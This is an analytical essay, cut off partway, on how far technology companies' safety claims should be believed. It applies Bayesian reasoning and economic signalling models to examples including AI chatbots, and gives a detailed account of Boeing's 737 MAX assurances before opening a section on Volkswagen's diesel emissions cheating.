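# Should safety claims by technology companies meet more scepticism when the technology is powerful and widely used?

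## What a safety claim says and how far it should be believed

A safety claim is a public statement by a developer that its product, safeguards or way of working keeps harm acceptably low. Aircraft makers make such claims about new jets, carmakers about exhaust systems and driver assistance, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies about chatbots and AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out many steps without a person directing each one). Most people who hear a safety claim cannot check it, because they did not see the tests and many could not interpret the results. They still have to decide whether to board the aircraft, buy the car or let a child talk to the chatbot, and regulators have to decide whether to allow these products to be sold.

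Many people feel that technology companies' safety claims deserve more scepticism when the technology is powerful and widely used. This is partly right, but it confuses whether companies tell the truth with how much harm an error would cause.

### Five kinds of claim

The simplest safety claim is "it is safe", as when a toymaker says that a toy is safe for three-year-olds. Nothing is free of risk, so the claim means something only once someone specifies how much harm is acceptable, to whom, and in what use. If a company specifies none of this, hardly any accident could refute its claim, because it can always answer that the customer misused the product.

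A claim that a technology is safer than the alternative is easier to check. A maker of self-driving cars might say that its cars crash less often per mile than human drivers do, which can be true even if the cars kill people every year. Readers can look for the crash rates, and the dispute is then about which drivers, roads and kinds of crash to compare.

A company may also claim that a particular safeguard in its product works. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm, such as a refusal, a filter, an alert or a monitor (journalists often call it a guardrail). Suppose a chatbot company says that its filter blocks instructions for making explosives. The filter may block ordinary requests but fail when someone tries to defeat it, and the claim does not cover harms unrelated to explosives.

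A company that says "We tested it and we monitor it" is describing its own conduct. Similarly, a carmaker that says it drove a prototype for a million miles has not said how the prototype performed. Its statement would still be true if it had found a fault and sold the car anyway. Listeners tend to infer that the product is safe, even though the company hasn't said so.

Another kind of safety claim is a promise, such as an AI developer's statement that it will hold back any model that fails its safety tests. How far to believe the promise depends on whether the company will still be willing and able to keep it when doing so hurts its business. Tests of today's product cannot settle that, so the useful evidence is the company's record with earlier promises and whether anybody can enforce this one.

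Companies easily switch between claiming that a technology is safe and claiming that it has been tested, with the first claim in the headline and the second in the small print. Good evidence that a technology has been tested is often weak evidence that it is safe.

### Two meanings of "more scepticism"

Being more sceptical of a claim can mean thinking it less likely to be true, or it can mean demanding more proof before acting on it. People often do one without the other. Someone who is 98 per cent sure that a wild mushroom is edible may still leave it on the plate, then buy a melon that he is only 80 per cent sure is ripe. He demands more proof about the mushroom, even though he is more confident about it, because a mistake would be worse.

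How strongly to believe a safety claim depends on the evidence and on how likely the company is to call its technology safe when it isn't. How much proof to demand depends on the consequences of being wrong. A technology's power directly affects how much proof to demand, but it affects how strongly to believe the claim only if makers of powerful technology are more likely than others to make false safety claims.

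### How far a company's word should move belief

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to measure what an assurance is worth. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Write $S$ for "the product is safe" and $E$ for the evidence, which may be a test result or simply the fact that the company said something:

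$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\text{not } S \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \text{not } S)}$$

The odds that a product is safe, given a statement or test result, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the product is safe than if it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that, for a diagnostic test, this ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If the ratio is one, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged, however confidently the claim is worded.

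In this example, which uses invented rates, an informed outsider thinks a product is 80 per cent likely to be safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. The company calls such a product safe 99 per cent of the time when it is safe and 90 per cent of the time when it is not. The claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which raises the odds to 4.4 to 1 and the probability to about 81.5 per cent. If the product instead passes a check that 95 per cent of safe products and 20 per cent of unsafe ones pass, the ratio is 4.75, which raises the odds to 19 to 1 and the probability to 95 per cent. The check raises the probability more because its result depends much more on whether the product is safe than the company's claim does.

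| What the outsider learns | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Belief in safety, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company says "safe" | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 81.5% |
| The company does not say "safe" | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 28.6% |
| The product passes the check | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 95% |
| The product fails the check | 5% | 80% | 0.0625 | 20% |

In this example, about four in five of the company's assurances turn out to be true, almost entirely because four in five of its products were safe to begin with. That record could make the company look like a more reliable source than it is. Repeating an assurance in ten press releases does not multiply the ratio ten times, because the company would have issued them all anyway.

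A check has the same weakness if unsafe products get through it. If their pass rate rises from 20 to 80 per cent, a pass lifts belief from 80 per cent to only 82.6 per cent, barely more than the company's word alone does. It therefore matters who does the checking, and who picks and pays them. Independent verification, meaning a check by people whom the company does not control and who can publish what they find, is useful to the extent that it keeps the pass rate of unsafe products down.

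### How sure is sure enough

A probability does not yet tell anyone what to do. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is true, $B$ the benefit of acting on it if it is true, and $L$ the loss from acting on it if it is false, both measured against not acting. Acting is worthwhile on average when

$$pB > (1-p)L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

The right-hand side is the standard of proof, which is how probable safety must be before it is reasonable to act on the claim. If the loss would be as large as the benefit, the standard is 50 per cent. If the loss would be nine times the benefit ($L = 9B$), it is 90 per cent. In the example above, the company's word leaves belief at 81.5 per cent, which is too low, and the check raises it to 95 per cent, which is enough. The two formulas combine into a single condition, that the prior odds times the likelihood ratio must exceed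 $L/B$. With prior odds of 4 and a loss of nine times the benefit, the likelihood ratio of the evidence must be above 2.25, whereas that of the company's word is 1.1.

Doctors know this rule as the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer devised for deciding whether to treat patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* sets it out with four outcomes (treated or untreated, ill or well). The threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. The benefit is what treatment gains for someone who is ill, and the harm is the damage it does to someone who is well. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, write the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is the same expression in different notation. When the benefit is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat if the chance of disease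 is above 10 per cent. Djulbegovic and colleagues also gave case descriptions to 41 respondents, nearly all practising physicians, and fewer of them chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell. A version of the model that included intuition and anticipated regret fitted their choices better than the formula alone.

The philosopher of science Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so whoever accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision must "depend on how serious a mistake would be". For example, we would want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project scientists had required it to be that no uncontrollable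 chain reaction would follow before they set off the first atomic bomb, and whether any of them had asked the question in that form.

Critics answered that a scientist need only report the probability and can leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. That may not be a sufficient answer, since a person can hold an estimate without treating it as settled. The dispute matters little for safety claims, because passengers, parents and regulators have to act whatever a scientist's job is.

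Researchers make judgments about error long before the public hears a number. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas borrows the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She finds the same risk in choosing methods, sorting data and reading results. Her main case is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years and mounted slices of liver on slides. Pathologists read the same slides three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts differed each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed among themselves even with a new classification, and settled the borderline cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed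 its regulation after the 1990 reading.

Douglas's argument holds even if nobody cheated. A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide harmless will rarely raise a false alarm but will miss some cancers, leaving the public to bear the consequences. Calling every doubtful slide a tumour shifts the burden to industry. Masking the slides would have been of limited help, because tissue damage at the higher doses revealed which rats had received them. The sample size also made harm easier to miss. With 50 animals at each dose, the experimenters could not have detected one extra cancer per hundred rats, so they could have accurately reported "no effect observed" even if the effect was real. A company that says "we tested it" has made many small decisions of this sort, and outsiders seldom learn whether those decisions made it more likely to miss harm or to raise a false alarm.

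### What power and reach change

A more powerful technology can do more damage when it fails, which directly raises the threshold unless the benefit grows as fast as the loss, $L$. The required probability is 90 per cent when the loss is nine times the benefit, and 99 per cent when it is 99 times. Even the good check in the example falls short of 99 per cent.

The same failure rate produces far more failures when a product is widely used. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation per million. A person who has one conversation a week could expect to meet one in about 19,000 years, and would rightly find the product safe in their own experience. If 1.2 billion users each have one conversation a week, the chatbot fails 1,200 times a week, or more than 62,000 times a year. A rival with the same defect and 10,000 such users would fail about once every two years, and perhaps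 nobody would trace the failure to the product. A trial of 10,000 conversations before release would have a 99% chance of finding no failures, and showing that the rate is really that low would take far more conversations.

Having more users does not by itself raise the standard of proof. If ten times as many people use a product, ten times as many suffer when it fails, but ten times as many also benefit when it works. $L$ and $B$ grow by the same factor, so $L/(L+B)$ does not change.

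Safety claims warrant more scepticism when harm grows faster than the number of users. Every copy of a program carries the same flaw, so hospitals and banks that would otherwise have covered for each other can fail at the same time. People build their work around a common product and cannot easily drop it when problems appear. Some of the harm falls on people who never used the product and gained nothing from it. These effects usually come with wide use, and they raise $L$ faster than $B$.

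Testing is also more worthwhile when a product has more users. In the earlier example, with $L = 9B$ and 80 per cent confidence, acting without a check has an expected value of $0.8B - 0.2 \times 9B = -B$, so it is better not to act, which has a value of zero. Acting only after a pass has an expected value of $0.8 \times 0.95 \times B - 0.2 \times 0.20 \times 9B = 0.4B$, so the check is worth $0.4B$ before subtracting its own cost. $B$ is far larger for a product with a billion users than for one with a thousand, while testing one design may cost much the same for both. A demand for outside testing that would be excessive for the smaller product can therefore be reasonable for the larger one.

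### Reasons to say "safe" regardless

None of this shows that large companies say false things more often, though there are reasons to suspect they do. An assurance of safety helps sell the product, and a company that admits doubt may lose customers to a competitor that does not. The company also has information its customers lack, such as internal test results, complaints and engineers' memos. This gap in knowledge is wider when the technology is complicated, because fewer outsiders could evaluate the evidence even if they had it.

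Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it does not itself make the sender worse off and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses what such messages can convey when a well-informed sender addresses a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

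In a simple case of their model, safety runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The customer wants to rely on the product exactly as much as its safety warrants, and the company wants him to rely on it by 0.1 more. Each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between the customer's actual reliance and the level that party wants. No equilibrium then has more than two distinct messages, in effect "poor" for safety below 0.3 and "good" for safety above it. A customer who hears "good" relies at 0.65, the middle of that range. Finer reports would fail because a company with a slightly worse product would use the better word, and the customer would learn to discount it. If the company wants an excess of only 0.05, three messages are possible. If it wants 0.25 or more, the customer learns nothing from what it says.

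According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when a sender and receiver have common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, and when their interests are directly opposed, no equilibrium is worth more to either side than one in which messages carry no information. Companies and customers fall between these extremes. A company does not want its customers to die, so their interests nearly coincide on obvious and immediate dangers. Their interests diverge on dangers that are rare, slow or hard to trace to the product.

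### What holds a company to the truth

A company that lies about safety may have to pay damages, and customers who catch the lie lose some of their trust in everything else it sells. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two classic theories of communication as extremes of a continuum. In the first, a speaker can lie without direct penalty, and in the second he can withhold information but cannot lie. Liability and reputation move a company some way from the first towards the second.

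It is hard to say from first principles how much the threat of lost reputation or lawsuits deters false safety claims, and a company's size can strengthen or weaken that threat. A large company has more reputation to lose and enough money to be worth suing, and more journalists watch it. But it can also afford better lawyers, and its customers may have nowhere else to go. Liability can also discourage a company from looking for faults, since a written finding may later be used in court. Both penalties depend on someone discovering the falsehood, which is least likely for rare and delayed harms, where the incentive to distort the truth is strongest.

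Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who can conceal data about his product but cannot misreport it, because the buyer can demand a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman withholds nothing that matters to the buyer. He could always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of the product's quality than the full data would. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so if they are never too low, they are never too high either.

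The result depends on what Milgrom calls the buyer's "extreme skepticism", the assumption that anything withheld is as bad as it could be. Suppose companies' test results run from A to E. Companies with an A publish. Silence then implies a B at best, so companies with a B publish too, and so on until only those with an E are silent and everybody knows it. On this argument, an outsider should treat an unpublished test result as a bad one.

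The conditions are demanding. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the sentence "I have reported everything I know". If outsiders cannot tell whether a company ran a test, a company with a bad result can pass for one that never tested. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the many available facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. If a product page lists four excellent test scores, for example, a sensible reader would assume that any score left out was no better than the worst of the four.

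Actual readers are less careful. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders in a laboratory game disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they got repeated feedback, and senders guessed the receivers' reactions accurately on average. Buyers of a technology that rarely fails get almost no feedback, so their scepticism probably does little to make companies disclose risks in the cases where disclosure is important.

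Power and reach thus raise the standard of proof for a safety claim, however honest the company is. They also give companies incentives both to tell the truth and to depart from it, and only the record of what companies said, what they knew and what outsiders later found can show which incentives prevail.

### Admissions, and warnings that sell

Some statements by companies deserve a good deal of belief on their own. In the table above, the company fails to say "safe" in 1 per cent of cases when the product is safe and in 10 per cent when it is not. Because the company almost always says "safe", its assurance is nearly worthless as evidence, but its failure to give one is a strong signal and lowers belief in safety from 80 per cent to under 29. An admission, such as "our filter let these requests through", works in the same way. A company has an interest in giving an assurance whether or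 not it is true, but not in making a damaging admission, so the most likely explanation for the admission is that it is true.

A company can still mislead when it admits a fault. It may admit a small fault to draw attention from a larger one, or describe last year's problem in order to praise this year's product. If a newspaper was about to print the story anyway, the admission is good evidence of the fault but poor evidence of candour. But a steady record of unforced admissions shows that the company does not call its products safe automatically. Suppose such a record persuades an outsider that the company would call an unsafe product safe in only 30 per cent of cases, rather than the 90 per cent he had assumed. Its assurance then has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 and raises his belief that the product is safe from 80 per cent to 93, enough to pass the 90 per cent threshold without any check.

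Critics of the AI industry object that a developer that calls its own technology dangerous is also telling investors and customers that it is powerful, so the warning may serve as an advertisement and not go against the company's interest. This is a serious objection, and its effect can be estimated. Suppose companies would issue such a warning in 60 per cent of cases when the danger is real and in 40 per cent when it is not. The likelihood ratio in favour of danger is then 1.5, so a listener who initially thought danger 20 per cent likely should raise that to about 27 per cent. An admission with a ratio of 10 would have raised it to 71 per cent. A marketing motive therefore makes a warning much weaker evidence of danger, but does not make it evidence of safety. It would be evidence of safety only if companies warned more often when there was no danger. A firm with a weak product and a need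 for attention might do that, but it is unlikely to be the general rule.

A company's report that a named safeguard failed last month, with enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the failure, is more credible than a warning that its technology might one day transform warfare, because the warning makes the company look impressive and the report does not. A claim is also much more credible if the company gives something up, for instance by delaying a product that customers were waiting to buy. Listeners do not need to be very confident that a warning is true to act on it. If relying on an unsafe product would do nine times as much harm as relying on a safe one would do good, caution is reasonable at any probability of danger above 10 per cent.

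Companies also tend to follow a warning with a reassurance, saying that because the technology is dangerous, it should be in careful hands such as theirs. That reassurance is an ordinary safety claim made in the company's own interest, and the warning does not make it more credible.

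## Boeing's assurances about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people, after Boeing had kept important facts about their flight-control software from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and pilots. This happened even though an airliner ought to be a good case for trusting a company's word. Nobody can hide a crash, and one can ruin the maker's reputation and bring hundreds of lawsuits. In the United States, the FAA, a specialist regulator, also has to certify a new model before airlines can fly it.

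The most detailed account of what Boeing knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Its main facts come from Boeing's emails, test records and presentations. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions about how the FAA came to misunderstand the software.

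### A new aircraft without new training

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo jet. It presented the MAX as an update to the 737 family that would need little extra pilot training, as WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports. This mattered to airlines because simulator training costs money and takes pilots off the schedule. In 2013 Boeing managers rejected an engineer's request for an additional airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training. Senior staff kept a countdown clock in their conference room to mark the programme's deadlines.

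The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position, and they made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage showed that the nose was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down, without any command from the pilots, by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

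The aircraft had two such sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push down the nose of an aircraft that was climbing normally, and it could do so again after the pilots had pulled the nose back up. The pilots could stop it with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, if they recognised the problem in time.

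Boeing had early evidence that pilots might not respond to a wrongful MCAS activation within the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the committee that it could find no record of having shared the result with the FAA.

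In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, emphasising a new function could have "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

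Boeing also knew that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. The committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, put the share at more than 80 per cent and wrote that Boeing concealed the defect for more than a year while it kept building the planes. Boeing was therefore relying on pilots to guard against an MCAS failure, although most of them did not know MCAS existed.

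### How Boeing employees came to check Boeing

The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Boeing describes a system to the FAA and analyses what would happen if it failed. The FAA then decides, based partly on what Boeing has told it, which approvals to keep and which to delegate. For a delegated approval, an authorised representative, who is a Boeing employee permitted to act for the FAA, checks that the design complies with the regulations. The FAA relies on that finding when it issues the certificate.

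This process went wrong from the start with MCAS. Boeing did not rate the risk as catastrophic in its analysis, so it designed the software to use a single sensor, according to the inspector general's findings quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process.

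Boeing also did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the 2016 redesign. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. FAA certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the first crash.

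The authorised representatives noticed some of the dangers. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Those concerns stayed inside Boeing. Four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39 per cent of those who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

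Delegation can work if the company's employees know the design better than government engineers do, as they usually will. But it weakens the check, because the same company pays the people who design the system and the people who approve it, and the regulator chooses what to examine based on what that company discloses. An unsafe design is then more likely to pass, so a certificate is weaker evidence of safety. When the FAA certified the MAX in 2017, its finding on MCAS was largely Boeing's own, although a passenger could have thought that Boeing and the government had separately found the plane safe.

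### The first crash and the reassurance that followed

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted, refurbished sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down and the crew struggled against it. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out what was happening and told them to use the two switches. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

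Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to handle unwanted movements of the stabiliser. Boeing then told airlines about MCAS, and within 48 hours newspapers reported that pilots had not known of it. On 27 November Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software". The officials also denied that one failure could bring down the aircraft, because they counted the trained pilot as part of the system. They expected to finish a fix in perhaps six weeks.

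When the pilots objected that the Lion Air crew had not known about MCAS, an official said Boeing's "commitment to safety is as great as yours". This was a claim about Boeing's intentions, and he may have believed it. It gave the pilots no information about the sensor, the broken alert or the simulator test. The committee could not tell whether the officials at the meeting knew all the critical details. Audio of the meeting became public only in May 2019, after the second crash.

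### Fifteen crashes from a small risk

Six days after that meeting, FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. They assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a service life of 30 years, and that one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated in error. Even with the emergency directive in force, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths, including some people on the ground. Gizmodo Australia gives the fleet's life as 30 to 45 years, which would make the same number of crashes less frequent.

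Few people would have noticed the risk from their own experience, as with the chatbot that fails once in a million conversations. Fifteen crashes in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one for every 9,600 aircraft-years, so an airline with 50 of the jets would expect a crash once in 192 years. Assuming four flights a day for each aircraft, the fleet would make about 210 million flights, and one in 14 million would end in a crash.

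The estimate also depends heavily on the pilots, because the number of crashes rises in proportion to the share who fail to handle a wrong activation of MCAS. The FAA put that share at one in a hundred, so the estimated 15 crashes imply about 1,500 wrong activations, or roughly one a week for 30 years. One in a hundred looks optimistic, given the test pilot's performance and the two Lion Air flights on which MCAS had already gone wrong. One of those flights had crashed, and an extra pilot had saved the other.

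The FAA expected Boeing to fix the fault by July 2019, about seven months after the estimate, so the risk it accepted was much smaller than the 15 crashes estimated for 30 years without a fix. The table shows the risk over those seven months, calculated from the FAA's rate and the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019, and then recalculated for less reliable pilots.

| Pilots who fail to respond properly | Expected crashes over 30 years, 4,800 aircraft | Expected crashes over 7 months, 387 aircraft |
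|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.2 |

On the FAA's assumption, there was about a 2 per cent chance of another crash before the fix, or between four and five expected deaths. Some regulators might accept that risk to avoid grounding hundreds of aircraft. If half of all crews failed, as a sample of only two flights suggested, the FAA should have expected about one more crash. The directive should have made crews more likely to respond correctly, but nobody knew by how much. The decision to keep the aircraft flying depended on how often crews would fail. The FAA had little evidence about this, and Boeing had an unfavourable test result that it had not shared.

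It is unclear how far up the FAA the estimate went. Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, told committee staff that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA refused to say which of its senior leaders had known of it. In February 2019 Bahrami and other FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, so more people were exposed to the fault each month.

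### The second crash, and what can be said for Boeing and the FAA

On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times and the aircraft crashed within about six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada, among others, grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The grounding lasted 20 months.

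The FAA has a reasonable defence for waiting those three days. The inspector general's 2023 review found that the agency had waited to obtain and interpret better data, and had not overruled its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The first flight data from Ethiopia arrived on 11 March but were not detailed enough to compare with those from Lion Air, and other information about the aircraft's configuration seemed to make MCAS a less likely cause (Airlinerwatch, 2023).

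Ambiguous evidence is a weaker defence for the previous four months, because the FAA could know that MCAS was dangerous without settling every cause of the Lion Air crash. The airline's maintenance was poor, and investigators rejected photographs that a mechanic had offered as proof of the sensor repair. They took a year to reach a full finding on the cause. But the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, later told the committee in writing that after the crash the agency knew that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that by the time it issued the emergency directive it had decided to require a design change.

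Boeing could also point out that the regulator agreed with it. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that it had identified erroneous sensor data as a hazard but, on the basis of "engineering judgment", had not analysed it in one of its main safety assessments, and that this broke no rule. The FAA's review found no breach either. In a statement published by Air Freight News (2020), Republican leaders on the House committee likewise said that the FAA had followed the certification process of the time. They may well be right, but in that case compliance was a poor guide to safety, and the FAA's agreement added little to Boeing's assurance because the agency had relied on Boeing for much of what it knew.

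### Reform of the check

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail, and the FAA must approve each of their employees who acts on its behalf. These rules address two of the main weaknesses in the approval of MCAS, but the FAA still delegates certification work to people employed by the manufacturer.

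Two months later the inspector general wrote that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*). In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (DOT OIG), the office doubted that the FAA's system could effectively identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. The office later examined how the FAA oversees the building of aircraft, as opposed to their design, and published its findings as *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective* (DOT OIG, 2024).

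Even after the crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing inappropriately influenced tests of the redesigned MAX, according to an investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee. These simulator tests, held while the FAA was checking the plane before letting it fly again, measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Boeing had earlier withheld its own test result on the same question.

### Who bears the loss, and when

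The threat of liability and a damaged reputation did not stop Boeing from withholding the facts or from reassuring pilots after the first crash. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put Boeing's losses at billions of dollars even before the grounding ended. Two Justice Department funds for victims' families total $944.5 million, and a Chicago jury recently awarded nearly $50 million to the family of one passenger.

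Part of the explanation is that the people who made the decisions were unlikely to bear the losses. After the MAX's first flight in 2016, Boeing gave its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options for keeping to schedule. By the time of the Lion Air crash, he had been working on another aircraft for almost a year, and the MAX programme's general manager had also moved to a different post. On the FAA's figures, a fleet of 300 aircraft would have a crash about once in 32 years. A manager who trusted such figures could expect a missed deadline to hurt him within months and any crash to happen after he had retired.

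Shareholders bear most of a company's losses and have found it hard to make the people in charge pay for them. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that a Delaware court dismissed a suit seeking to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for safety and manufacturing problems that led to a later accident. Lawsuits by victims do not necessarily hold individuals responsible either. Nadia Milleron, whose daughter Samya Stumo died in the Ethiopian crash, says in Fraternité's *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme* that by accepting liability, Boeing limited the trial to how much it would pay and avoided an inquiry into who was responsible.

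The threat of punishment also works best on people who know they are saying something false. Teal, who was in charge of the MAX's engineering, told the committee that he did not learn of the ten-second test until he was preparing for his interview in 2020. If that is right, he could have called the plane safe in good faith while Boeing's own files contained evidence to the contrary.

After a crash, liability may even make reassurance more attractive. If Boeing had admitted in November 2018 that MCAS was dangerous, the admission would have strengthened the Lion Air families' claims and might have grounded its best-selling aircraft. Telling pilots they could handle the problem was cheaper as long as there was no other crash. The threat of lawsuits and lost reputation may have prevented other false assurances, though nobody can count them. It was not enough here, even though the potential losses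 were about as large as a manufacturer can face.

Criminal prosecution might have been a stronger threat, but it came late and ended without convicting Boeing. Prosecutors charged the company in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA and agreed not to pursue the case if it paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. In January 2024, two days before that agreement was to expire, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The Justice Department found that May that Boeing had breached the agreement, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), whose author represented victims' families. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms.

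In 2025 the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea in return for about $1.1 billion: a fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for Boeing to spend on compliance, safety and quality. Prosecutors argued that a jury might have acquitted Boeing, and Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal. According to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse, but he wrote that the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability". An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026. More than seven years after the second crash, payments from the newer of the two victims' funds are due to begin, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*.

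## Volkswagen's diesel cars and tests that can be recognised

Boeing's own employees did much of the checking of the 737 MAX, but tests designed by outsiders can also miss problems. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a required laboratory test designed by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 of them in the United States with software that switched the pollution controls fully on for the test and weakened them in normal driving.

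### What "clean diesel" claimed

Diesel engines use little fuel but tend to produce a lot of nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that contribute to respiratory illness. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC, alleged in a lawsuit that Volkswagen had spent seven years advertising its "clean diesel" cars to Americans, including at the Super Bowl, as cutting NOx by 90 per cent and emitting less of it than petrol cars. The advertisements also called the cars "50-state compliant", a claim that they met California's rules as well as the federal ones.

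That last claim was much more specific than "it is safe". The law limited NOx emissions to 0.07 grams per mile, a standard test measured them, and each model had a certificate showing that it had passed. A careful buyer had more reason to believe this claim than most of what companies say about their products.

### How the test worked, and how the software recognised it

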